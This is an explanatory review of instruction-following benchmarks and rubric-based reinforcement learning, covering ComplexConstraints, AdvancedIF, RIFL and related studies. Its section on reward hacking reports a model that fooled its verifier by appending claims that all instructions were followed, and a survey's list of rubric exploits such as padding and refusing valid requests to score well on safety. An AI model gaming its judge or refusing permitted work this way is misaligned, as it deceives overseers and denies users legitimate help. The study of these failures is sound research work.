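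Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used 8,627 of these questions to compare the effects of invented medical evidence for a wrong option and a bare statement that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the evidence and 49% after the bare statement. Attributing the statement to an authority raised the rate by 71 percentage points over the unaltered question, while attributing it to a patient raised it by 4 points. This suggests that the main problem is deference to apparent authority, so teaching the model more medicine would probably not fix it. A doctor might not notice the problem, because in a subset of the questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible answers after the bare statement didn't mention that statement.

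Whole conversations can also mislead models. *MedDialBench* (2026) used a simulated patient who could behave in unhelpful ways, and diagnostic performance suffered most when the patient invented information. The performance of five frontier models fell by 38.8 to 54.1 percentage points in each model's worst condition.

Two remedies helped in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Warning three models that the added context might be false reduced the share of abandoned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a search tool cut that share from 81.5% to 16.1% on medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, although a smaller Gemini model with the same tool still abandoned 40.7%. Pan and colleagues propose training models on the failures their agent finds. They did not test this and acknowledge that developers could overfit their models to the particular alterations in the test.

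## ComplexConstraints: prompts with dozens of requirements

Pan and colleagues proposed training models on the failures their agent found, but did not try it. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with data written by specialists, trained a model on difficult prompts and tested it on prompts it had never seen.

ComplexConstraints prompts are workplace requests, such as a staff rota or a shopping list for a new office. Each has 10 to 40 marking criteria. The prompts require little obscure knowledge and are difficult mainly because a model has to keep track of many requirements at once, and meeting one often changes what it takes to meet another.

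### From program-checked rules to expert rubrics

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses a program to mark every answer in the same way. This makes the test cheap and consistent, but the program cannot measure whether an answer is useful, so nonsense can pass. The test has also become easy for frontier models, which score above 80%, according to Surge AI. Mehta and colleagues cite evidence that models tuned to such rules do badly on new ones. Another benchmark, IFBench, was built to test this.

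FollowBench (2024) adds constraints to an instruction level by level, and models perform worse as the constraints accumulate. InFoBench (2024) splits an instruction into yes-or-no questions, so a tester can see which requirement a model missed.

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing benchmarks concentrate on the types of constraint and neglect how constraints combine. It introduces ComplexBench, a benchmark built around a classification of those combinations. The pharmacist's handover note shows why combinations matter, since a list of unrelated rules would not have tested whether the model could recognize that the kidney rule overrides the rule about unchanged medicines.

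Questions taken from the wording of a request still missed constraints the user never wrote down. An expert writing a rubric can cover these by adding criteria for what any colleague would expect. HealthBench used such rubrics for medicine, and AdvancedIF used them for general instructions.

*RECAST*, by Guo, Liu and colleagues, reports that models often struggle when a prompt states more than ten requirements. This is partly because a longer list gives a model more chances to miss something, even if the length doesn't confuse it. To find out whether long lists make a model worse at following each requirement, a tester has to check whether it misses a larger share of them.

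### How Surge AI built the prompts

The public benchmark has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, an average of about 21 per prompt. Surge AI based the prompts on situations from the daily work of people such as film producers, restaurant managers, teachers and administrators.

In one prompt, four crew members on a film shoot have tested positive for COVID. The user wants a memo to the crew, a contact-tracing list, a revised shooting schedule and a formal letter to the bond company (which guarantees that the film gets finished). The memo must be calm and not name the infected crew members, although the contact-tracing list depends on knowing who they are. The new schedule must move interior scenes to later in the week without breaking union rules on rest. The rubric has 33 criteria.

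Another prompt asks for a plan to equip an office for a team of six on £3,000. The answer must be an email to the boss with prices and totals. Nobody except the boss may receive more than £500 of equipment, standing desks have priority, one employee has a medical need, and desk plants don't count towards anyone's individual budget. If the boss is one of the six and the other five each use their full £500, only £500 remains for the boss and all the plants. A model that treats each limit separately could keep to every individual cap and still exceed the £3,000 total.

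These prompts mix several kinds of constraint. Some are conditional or unstated, as in the handover note. Surge AI also describes planning constraints, which require one arrangement that satisfies several conditions at once. In multistep constraints, each step uses the result of the one before. Negative constraints forbid something, such as naming the sick crew members.

A specialist drafts each prompt and a reference answer, and the rubric is written against that answer. A second specialist reviews the work independently, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Mehta and colleagues also label every criterion as explicit or implicit, and as objective or subjective. The fields described on Surge AI's *ComplexConstraints* dataset page don't include these labels, so outsiders would have to relabel the criteria to find out whether models mostly miss the implicit ones.

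The same process produced a separate set of 1,000 prompts for training. Business writing makes up 39% of the training set and scheduling 22%. The rest includes sorting data, personal plans, calculations and some creative writing. Each prompt in both sets is a single message.

The specialists adjusted the difficulty by running drafts on a frontier model. Mehta and colleagues write that the difficulty "is not artificially engineered" and comes from the realism of the prompts, but they also explain that prompt writers can test a draft on frontier models and revise it until it falls in the right range. A revised prompt may still be realistic, but the scores then measure performance on requests adjusted to be hard, not on typical office work. As with HealthBench Professional, this could also lower the score of the model used to set the difficulty. The paper does not name that model.

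### Writing criteria that a model can mark

Mehta and colleagues give three rules for writing rubrics. They designed the rules for training as well as testing, because a badly written criterion does more damage when a model learns from it.

The first rule is that each criterion should test one thing, but an author can split criteria too finely, so Mehta and colleagues recommend the smallest *meaningful* unit. For example, one criterion for the handover note was that it ask for a dose check on gabapentin. Suppose an author splits this into three criteria: the note mentions gabapentin, it mentions a dose, and it asks for a check. A note that says "gabapentin dose unchanged, please check the vancomycin" would meet all three, but the colleague reading it wouldn't check the gabapentin, so training on those criteria would reward a confident mistake.

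The second is to grade against what the user wants, not just the literal wording. The author first reads several models' answers, then restates in their own words what the user is asking for and why, and writes the rubric for that restatement. Reading answers first helps because models misread requests in ways an author might not anticipate. But an author who has just read four similar answers may overlook a good approach that none of them took.

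The third is to test the judge on every criterion. The author marks the reference answer by hand and checks that the model judge agrees. If it doesn't, the author looks for ambiguity in the criterion's wording. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation. The author replaced the word "alliteration" with a definition, the repetition of consonant sounds at the start of stressed syllables, and the judge then marked the criterion correctly.

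A judge that accepted everything would agree with the author whenever the reference answer met the criterion. The author therefore also edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes too. For the gabapentin criterion, the author could delete the request for a dose check but leave the drug's name in the note. If the judge still marks the criterion as met, it is probably responding to the name.

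This check is sensible and takes little effort, but it covers only one way of failing. A model in training produces thousands of answers, and some will fail in ways the author never tried. Authors can make the judge less likely to err by writing the correct fact into the criterion, so that the judge compares the answer with that fact instead of relying on memory.

### What a 40.4% task pass rate means

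On 3 June 2026, the best model passed every criterion on 40.4% of the tasks. The table shows some of the 18 models. The last column gives the calculated share of criteria each model would need to meet, as explained below.

| Model | Task pass rate, June 2026 (%) | Share of criteria met, if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.9 | 94.9 |
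| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.7 | 93.6 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 16.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 86.0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.4 | 75.9 |

Suppose every task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one with the same probability $p$, regardless of how it does on the others. Its task pass rate is $p^{20}$. For the best model,

$$p^{20}=0.404,\qquad p=0.404^{1/20}\approx 0.956.$$

So a model could fail six tasks in ten while meeting about 19 of every 20 criteria. The task pass rate also exaggerates differences between good models. In the table, an increase from 86% to 95% of criteria met raises the task pass rate from about 5% to nearly 39%.

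An answer can fail because of one small error. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives an example from another Surge AI test, in which models answer questions about professional documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash explained the forms of an inherited connective-tissue disorder linked to one gene and met 10 of 11 criteria, but it failed the task because it listed a related syndrome as a separate form of the disorder.

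The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. Surge AI gives the example of an expense claim in which a model must convert a foreign currency, apply a daily limit and put the result in a report. If the exchange rate is wrong, the converted amount, the comparison with the limit and the total may be wrong too, so one mistake can make the model fail several criteria. Some prompts are also harder than others.

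When failures cluster like this, a model can have the same task pass rate while meeting a much lower share of criteria. For example, a model that answered 40.4% of the tasks perfectly and failed half the criteria on each of the others would meet only 70.2% of criteria overall, not 95.6%. Competing constraints have the opposite effect, because they spread failures across more tasks and make perfect answers rarer. Adding a standing desk, for instance, may satisfy the priority rule but break the budget.

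The only published pair of figures suggests that failures cluster in some tasks more than they would if the criteria were independent. In *Complex Constraints*, the software company Nanonets reports that its own system met 90.0% of the criteria and passed 45.0% of the tasks. If each task had 21 independent criteria, a system that met 90% of them would pass only about 11% of tasks. Even with 10 criteria per task, the fewest in the benchmark, it would pass 35%. Nanonets tested its own product and nobody has audited the result, so it is poor evidence of how good the system is. It is better evidence about whether the criteria are independent, because a generous judge would have raised both figures.

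Clustering also matters to a developer fixing the failures. If one wrong exchange rate caused four missed criteria, the developer has one fault to repair, but counting missed criteria would make it look like four.

The order of the leading models is uncertain. The top seven all scored between 33.6% and 40.4%, and with 75 prompts, the margin of error on a pass rate near 40% could be as much as 11 percentage points either way. Comparing models on the same prompts is somewhat more precise than this margin suggests, but a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better.

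The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model was eight times better at office work. If the older model made one recurring error that broke a single criterion in most prompts, it would fail nearly every task. The published scores don't include the breakdown by criterion that would show whether this happened.

All-or-nothing scoring also means that one unreasonable criterion can make a whole task impossible to pass. In PRBench, outside experts disputed roughly one criterion per task. *ComplexIF* (2026), a newer benchmark that uses both programs and a model judge, addresses this by keeping a task only if a strong model can satisfy every constraint. Surge AI relies on its second reviewer and the reference answer instead. There is also no score for human professionals, which would show how many of these tasks a competent person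 passes outright.

### Scores since June

Scores have risen quickly. In late November 2026, Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page listed Gemini 4 Hydrogen first on ComplexConstraints at 73.7%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon at 72.9%. All of the top six scored above 70%, including GPT-6 Astra at 70.8%. Ten days earlier, before the two Gemini models were added, Surge AI's list included Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 67.9% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.2%.

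If these are still task pass rates, the independent calculation puts Gemini 4 Hydrogen at about 98.5% of criteria. It would then miss about 1.5%, roughly a third of what the best model missed in June. Most of the rubrics would also have to be fair, because passing 73.7% of 75 tasks requires at least 56 of them to be possible to pass. Faulty criteria could therefore be blocking no more than 19.

However, the page calls the figure only a "score", and Surge AI does not use the same pass mark everywhere. On its tax benchmark, an attempt passes if it meets 95% of the rubric, so an attempt at a task with 20 criteria could miss one and still pass. Again assuming independence, a model that meets every criterion on 40.4% of tasks would meet at least 19 of 20 on 78%. A change in the pass mark could therefore account for the whole rise. There is no sign that Surge AI changed the pass mark for ComplexConstraints,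 but no model appears in both the June table and the November top six, so the two sets of scores can't be compared for the same model.

A model's score on GDP.pdf can depend heavily on how the test is run. Surge AI lists Gemini 4 Neon at 53.4%, while Artificial Analysis, which ran the test itself and required every criterion to pass, gives the same model 33.4%. The judge, the pass mark or the way each company prepared the documents could explain the difference.

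Memorisation is another possible reason for the rise, because the 75 prompts and their rubrics are public. Developers may also have trained their models on similar material without using the benchmark itself. Mehta and colleagues set out to show that such training can make models better at this kind of work.

### Turning the criteria into a reward

When rubric scores are the reward in reinforcement learning, a model learns most from prompts it sometimes succeeds on. If every attempt gets full marks or every attempt gets zero, the scores give no reason to prefer one attempt over another.

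Before training, the small model in the experiment met 57.9% of the criteria. If it met each criterion independently at that rate, it would meet all of 20 criteria about once in 56,000 attempts, so it would learn almost nothing from a reward given only for perfect answers. With partial credit, an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores 0.93 and one that meets 15 scores 0.5, so training can favour the first.

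The full formula divides the criteria into three groups. Let $R$ be the required criteria, $B$ those that can only earn a bonus and $P$ those that can only incur a penalty. For each criterion $c$, the judge sets $s_c$ to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{c\in R}s_c+\frac{\alpha}{|B|}\sum_{c\in B}s_c-\frac{\beta}{|P|}\sum_{c\in P}(1-s_c).$$

The bars mean the number of criteria in a group, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the bonus and the penalty. A group with no criteria contributes zero to the reward. Suppose an answer meets 8 of 10 required criteria and 1 of 2 bonus criteria, and breaks 1 of 4 penalty criteria. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.4$, its reward is 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

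The penalty group prevents answers from earning credit just for meeting a negative constraint. If the requirement not to name sick crew members were in the required group, a blank page would earn credit for it. In the penalty group, an answer loses points for naming someone but gains none for leaving names out.

In the ComplexConstraints experiment, though, Mehta and colleagues made every criterion required and set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to zero, so the reward was the share of criteria met. The results therefore support partial credit but provide no evidence for the bonus and penalty terms, which Mehta and colleagues leave for further study.

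### The Qwen3-4B experiment

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba with about 4 billion parameters. They used about 900 of the 1,000 training prompts and kept the rest for testing. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged the answers during training.

Training raised the model's criterion pass rate on the prompts kept for testing from 57.9% to 73.4%, reducing missed criteria by more than a third. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger scored 73.9% without this training.

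The comparison with the larger model is less dramatic than it sounds, because the two models differed in more than size. The small one was a "Thinking" version, which works through a problem before answering, while the large one was an "Instruct" version. The large model also hadn't received the same training, which might have improved it too. A small model that does this well could still be useful in office software that needs to run cheaply, but the result doesn't show that 900 good examples can replace size in general.

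Surge AI gives examples of how the model's answers changed after training. In one task, the model had to schedule restaurant staff with limited availability and legal limits on minors' hours. The original model wrote "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift, while the trained model produced a full schedule and marked only the shifts that nobody could legally fill. In a task about assigning more than 30 children at a summer camp, the trained model dealt with the strict rules on siblings and medical needs first, while the original ignored the hardest ones. Surge AI chose these examples, so they don't show how common the improvement was.

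Training should at least improve results on more prompts from the same source, so Mehta and colleagues also used two benchmarks that had played no part in the training, AdvancedIF and Scale AI's *MultiChallenge*. MultiChallenge tests four abilities in longer conversations: keeping to an instruction from the first message, recalling details about the user, revising a document over several rounds and staying consistent with earlier answers.

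| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2 | 36.6 | 8.4 |
| – single message | 34.1 | 40.1 | 6.0 |
| – instructions in a system prompt | 22.5 | 34.9 | 12.4 |
| – instructions from earlier messages | 28.8 | 35.9 | 7.1 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 | 10.1 |
| – keeping to the first instruction | 23.6 | 45.7 | 22.1 |
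| – consistency with earlier answers | 33.5 | 44.0 | 10.5 |
| – recalling details about the user | 59.5 | 65.3 | 5.8 |

The training prompts were all single messages, so the large gains in conversations are surprising. Mehta and colleagues suggest that both require the same skill, keeping track of many requirements, whether these arrive together or over several messages. The large gain on system prompts fits this explanation, since a system prompt is also a list of standing instructions. The researchers did not test their explanation against others, such as the model having learned to check its work more carefully in general.

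The paper gives no separate result for MultiChallenge's fourth ability, revising documents, which is the closest of the four to everyday office writing. If all four count equally towards the overall score, the gain in document revision was only about 2 points.

A second experiment makes it less likely that the improvement was limited to one small model. Mehta and colleagues report training a much larger open model, GLM 4.6, with expert rubrics in CoreCraft, a simulated company where models use software to deal with customers and orders. After training, the model passed 36.8% of unseen CoreCraft tasks, up from 25.4%. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests of software tool use that the training had not covered.

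### How far to trust the gains

Chance affects each training run, for example through the order of the prompts and the answers the model happens to try. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on ComplexConstraints only once. They acknowledge that they don't know how much the results would vary between runs, and advise readers to rely on the rough size of each gain rather than the exact number. A rise of 15.5 points is probably too large for chance to explain, but the smaller gains, such as 5.8 points for recalling details, need a second run before anyone builds on them.

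A more serious worry is that the model may have learned to raise the judge's score without doing what the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. A model might claim that a schedule respects everyone's days off when it doesn't, or write longer answers because the judge tends to score them higher. Mehta and colleagues looked for both problems by reading pairs of answers from before and after training, and found no systematic loss of quality. They don't say how many pairs they read or whether the readers knew which answer came from which model.

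The results on the outside benchmarks are better evidence. AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge have their own grading procedures, so a trick that worked only on GPT-5-mini with Surge AI's rubrics would probably not have raised those scores. A trick that exploited a weakness many judges share, such as a preference for long answers, still could have. OpenAI subtracts points for length on HealthBench Professional, but this reward had no length penalty, and the paper does not report whether the answers got longer. Publishing the lengths and having specialists grade a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer would resolve much of this doubt.

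MultiChallenge is also the more independent of the two outside tests. The paper describes AdvancedIF as independently developed, but Surge AI said in its announcement that it helped Meta build the test. If Surge AI's habits shaped both sets of rubrics, some of the 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF may come from learning those habits. Scale AI built MultiChallenge by editing machine-written conversations, and the gain there was larger.

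Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It wrote the benchmark, runs the ranking and supplies the kind of expert data that the paper recommends. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the paper discloses that they come from a single run, but it does make the missing comparison important. The experiment shows that training with expert rubrics is better than no further training, but a developer deciding whether to pay for experts needs to know how it compares with something cheaper.

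One could test this by training the same model on the same 900 prompts, once with the experts' rubrics and once with rubrics written by another model. Mehta and colleagues instead cite a separate study in which judgements based on human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than those based on model-written ones. That is a good reason to expect the experts' rubrics to train a better model, but the study measured the accuracy of marking, not what a model learns. Outsiders would struggle to run the comparison because the paper's data statement covers only the 75 benchmark prompts, not the training set.

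## AdvancedIF: using failed instructions to train models

In adversarial data collection, people write examples meant to defeat a particular model, and developers then train a model on those examples. Meta used a version of this method to build AdvancedIF, a test of how well models follow instructions, which Meta released in November 2025. Experiments with older models found that such training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, though it seems reasonable to expect a model to learn most from what it gets wrong.

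### Three rounds of trying to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) concerns natural language inference, in which a model reads a short text and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Paid writers received a text and one of these labels, and tried to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. Other people checked the statements that fooled the model. The test sets contained only confirmed failures, but the training data also included statements the model had judged correctly.

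After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and asked writers to fool it. Confirmed failures fell from 18.3% of the examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and were 8.6% in the third, which added news, fiction and other kinds of text.

The results for BERT, an early Google language model, show what the extra rounds contributed. The writers attacked BERT in the first round, so it scored zero on that round's test by design. In later rounds, they attacked another model, RoBERTa. Guessing would score 33% on each of the three rounds' tests. MNLI is an ordinary test of the same skill.

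| BERT's training data | Round 1 test (%) | Round 2 test (%) | Round 3 test (%) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |

Training BERT on the first round's data helped it considerably on that round's test but very little on the third round's. Later rounds supplied more data, but Nie and colleagues found that examples from those rounds were more useful even in equal amounts. One likely reason is that writers have to find new tricks once the model has learned the old ones. Statements that depended on numbers or dates fell from 38% of a sample from the first round to 10% of a sample from the third, although the new kinds of text may explain some of that drop.

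Adding the adversarial examples to the ordinary training data barely lowered scores on ordinary tests. BERT lost about a point on MNLI, and RoBERTa lost nothing. But training RoBERTa only on adversarial examples cut its score on SNLI, another ordinary test, from 92.6% to 83.5%. The adversarial set was much smaller than the ordinary one, which may explain part of the drop.

### When failed examples make a model worse

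The ordinary data included SNLI and MNLI's own training examples, so good scores on them were weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar material. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Workers read the opening of a Wikipedia article and wrote five questions that the passage answered. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, while others wrote without a model.

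The researchers then trained some models on adversarial questions and others on the same number of ordinary ones. Adversarial training improved scores on other adversarial tests, by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points for RoBERTa, but lowered scores on most other tests. BERT did significantly worse with adversarial training on 9 of 12 outside question sets, and by more than 10 points on six of them. For example, it answered 23.5% of biomedical questions correctly after training on questions that had fooled it, compared with 35.1% after training on ordinary ones.

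Much of the harm came from keeping only the questions that had fooled the model. On SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia, BERT's scores were as follows:

| Training questions | BERT's score on SQuAD (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 56.4 |
| A random sample of what the adversarial writers wrote | 51.9 |
| Only the questions that fooled BERT | 42.6 |

Trying to fool the model lowered the score by 4.5 points, and discarding the failed attempts lowered it by another 9.3. The discarded questions covered things BERT already did well. Among the ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in an equally large set of questions that had fooled BERT, so a model trained on the fooling questions gets less practice with dates. Adding 23,100 older ordinary questions to the training data didn't fully solve the problem. BERT still scored 9.4 points lower on SQuAD when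 trained with the fooling questions than with new ordinary ones.

Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and their models were tiny by current standards and learned a single task. The size of the loss may be different for frontier models. But any developer who keeps only failures changes the mix of examples a model learns from, and so runs the same risk.

### How Meta built AdvancedIF

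*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,645 prompts, all written by people hired through Surge AI. Each writer also wrote a rubric of up to 20 criteria for their own prompt, and other people reviewed it. The benchmark includes only prompts on which a model's final answer broke at least one instruction, which is another case of difficulty selection.

There are three kinds of prompts. Single-message prompts contain at least six instructions, such as rules about tone, length or forbidden words. In conversation prompts, the final answer must respect something from earlier, such as a rule the user set at the start or a change to the second draft of a document. The rest put instructions in a system prompt.

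OpenAI's o3-mini judges the answers, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 averaged 77.9%, the highest of the models tested in 2025. The last column below gives an estimate of the share of criteria GPT-5 met, assuming as before that its failures were independent.

| Where the instructions are | Prompts | Average criteria | GPT-5's task pass rate (%) | Share of criteria met, if independent (%) |
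|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single message | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Earlier in the conversation | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9 | 95.1 |
| The system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8 | 96.8 |

GPT-5's pass rate was lowest on system prompts, but those prompts also have the longest rubrics. After allowing for rubric length, instructions from earlier in a conversation seem to have been the hardest for it to follow.

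### RIFL: from prompts to a reward

He and colleagues also developed a training method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Separate copies of Maverick wrote the rubrics, judged the answers and learned from the results.

People wrote the training prompts, but having experts write a rubric for every one would have been impractical. The researchers therefore trained a copy of Maverick on thousands of expert rubrics and had it write the rest. To check its work, they measured precision ($P$, the share of its criteria that an expert had also written) and recall ($R$, the share of the expert's criteria that it found). The F1 score combines the two:

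$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Training raised this score from 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall were equal, the trained generator would miss about a fifth of the expert's criteria, and about a fifth of the criteria it wrote would not be on the expert's list. Some of these may still be reasonable.

The second copy of Maverick was trained as the verifier, the model that judges responses. It first learned to imitate experts' verdicts on about 5,000 prompts. In one example, a guide to hikes in the Ozarks met six of seven criteria but failed the other because its headings were bold but not also italic and underlined. The verifier was then trained on about 14,000 more prompts, with a reward for each verdict that matched an expert's.

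| Judge | F1 agreement with human markers |
|---|---|
| Maverick without training | 0.515 |
| After imitating experts | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, for comparison | 0.723 |

The improvement is large, but a verifier that scores 0.728 still makes many errors. If the score covers all criteria together, for every 100 positive verdicts that the verifier and the expert shared, only one of them gave about 75 more.

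In the last stage, the main model wrote answers and the verifier graded them. An answer received 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so the hiking guide would have received 0.

### What the training improved

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 | 6.7 |
| – single message | 60.7 | 66.4 | 5.7 |
| – earlier in the conversation | 51.0 | 56.4 | 5.4 |
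| – system prompt | 42.4 | 51.5 | 9.1 |
| MultiChallenge | 37.4 | 40.3 | 2.9 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 | 0.1 |

The gain on AdvancedIF is probably real, because o3-mini judged the final results rather than the verifier that had supplied the reward. It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond AdvancedIF, because Surge AI supplied both the training prompts and the benchmark. MultiChallenge is a more independent test, but it has only 273 conversations, so a gain of 2.9 points is about eight conversations. Surge AI's own training had raised the MultiChallenge score of the much smaller Qwen3-4B by about 10 points.

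The experiment shows that training on demanding, expert-written prompts can work. It doesn't show that failed prompts are better training material than ordinary ones, because He and colleagues did not train a second model on unfiltered prompts.

The AdvancedIF paper compares three ways of calculating the reward. The all-or-nothing reward gave the best average on the benchmark (58.1%), and a partial-credit reward, equal to the share of criteria met, gave 53.6%. The paper reports 55.7% for a mixture of the two, but the three category scores it publishes for that mixture average 52.8%, so at least one of those numbers is wrong. The partial-credit results are also odd, because the model trained that way scored lower on single messages than it had before training, but higher on conversations than the all-or-nothing version.

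He and colleagues suggest that partial credit adds noise because the verifier makes mistakes on individual criteria. This is not very convincing, since one mistaken verdict changes partial credit slightly but can change an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0. They also suggest, more plausibly, that the all-or-nothing reward trains the model for exactly what the benchmark measures, because the benchmark counts only perfect answers. Maverick could also learn from such a reward because it already passed about half the tasks, whereas the small model in Surge AI's experiment would almost never have earned one.

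### How a model learns to please its judge

Reward hacking can start when the judge rewards a bad answer by mistake, because training then makes such answers more common. The model does not need to know that it has a judge or intend to deceive it.

The mathematics of the training objective suggests when this will be worst. RIFL looks for a model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

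The first term is the average reward. The second, scaled by $\beta$, penalizes moving away from the original model, $\pi_0$. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$. With rewards of 0 and 1, every accepted answer gets the same boost, including any accepted by mistake.

Suppose that in 1,000 tries at a hard prompt, the original model gives one correct answer and 10 bad answers that the judge accepts. Training makes both kinds more likely by the same factor, so by the time nearly all answers earn a reward, about 91% of them (10 in 11) are bad. On an easier prompt, where the original model gives 500 correct answers and 10 bad ones that the judge accepts, only about 2% are bad after training.

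Judging errors therefore matter most on prompts where the model rarely succeeds, and selecting for difficulty favours those prompts. The calculation treats each prompt separately, but training a real model on one prompt also affects its responses to others, so a trick learned on hard prompts could also appear on easy ones.

In early versions of RIFL, the model misled the verifier by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric, one requiring a clean answer without lengthy self-assessment and the other requiring that the answer not break off mid-sentence. In one published comparison, the model had to write number jokes for a kindergarten class. Without the extra criteria, it followed each joke with a note on the requirements it had met and then repeated the whole set, whereas with them it wrote only five jokes.

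Another example compares the trained verifier with the untrained judge. The prompt asked for a child's party invitation, written by a friendly dragon and containing only five exclamation marks. The model trained with the untrained judge used far too many, then began discussing the count and repeatedly rewriting the invitation. The model trained with the trained verifier wrote a single clean invitation, but used ten exclamation marks. The trained verifier appears to have prevented the rambling without teaching the model to count. Both comparisons are single examples, so they illustrate the problem but can't show how much either remedy reduces it.

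*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes three ways to exploit a rubric: surface pattern matching, which means repeating the rubric's own language; padding an answer so that it seems complete; and meeting one criterion at the expense of another. For example, a model might refuse valid requests to score well on safety. Shan and Shao present this classification as their own synthesis of the literature, so it is better used as a list of exploits to look for than as a measure of how often they happen.

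### Testing on constraints the model has not practised

When a program counts exclamation marks, a model can't pass by claiming that the count is correct. But it can still overfit to checkable constraints by learning a separate routine for each type. IFEval has only 25 types, so a developer could raise a model's score without making it better at following instructions in general. IFBench uses 300 human-written prompts to test whether the skill carries over to new checkable constraints. The evidence Mehta and colleagues cite suggests that it often doesn't.

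A score gap between two different benchmarks is not enough to show overfitting. Before RIFL, Maverick scored 89.9% on IFEval and 60.7% on AdvancedIF's single-message prompts. AdvancedIF's longer rubrics can explain the whole difference without any failure on unfamiliar constraints, because a model that met 90% of separate requirements would pass only about 46% of prompts with 7.4 criteria each. IFBench is a fairer comparison with IFEval because both use constraints that a program can check.

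A developer can build a similar test by holding back some types of constraint from training, for example 5 of 25. If scores improve on all 25, the model has probably learned something general. If they improve only on the 20 it was trained on, it has learned how to handle those types. Holding back prompts at random would not distinguish these cases, because the same types would appear in both training and testing.

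RIFL's results on IFEval say little either way, since Maverick was already near 90% and had little room to improve.

### Autorubric: checking the gain with a second judge

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used AdvancedIF's 402 single-message prompts to train a small Qwen3 model. Autorubric is their open-source software for marking answers against rubrics. They trained on about 80% of the prompts and used the other 81 to check progress. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers, at a cost of about $12 for the whole run.

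The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. The fall suggests that the training itself had become less effective, though the experiment doesn't establish why. The model doesn't seem to have been successfully exploiting its judge, since that would have kept the score high while the answers got worse. Memorising the training prompts would also have raised the score.

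Rao and Callison-Burch tested ten versions of the model during training and reported the best one. Its average score on the 81 prompts rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so padding can't explain the gain.

Choosing the best of ten versions exaggerates the improvement, because some versions will look better by luck. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the ten results as independent, suggests that the best version would have looked about 0.02 better even if training had no effect. That is about half of the reported gain of 0.039.

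The researchers then had the original model and the chosen version write new answers, which a different judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marked. The gain shrank to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. The model could have partly learned to write answers that Gemini marks highly, but the smaller gain could also be due entirely to the new answers, which removed some of the luck involved in choosing the best version. Both judges would have to mark the same answers to isolate the effect of the judge.

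The trained model also did slightly better on IFEval, which was not part of its training. Scores held steady or improved in eight of nine constraint groups, but the overall change was small enough to be due to chance.

### Rubrics as Rewards: the same judge for training and testing

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on about 20,000 medical prompts. In their best method, the judge gave one score from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric, instead of marking each criterion and adding up the results.

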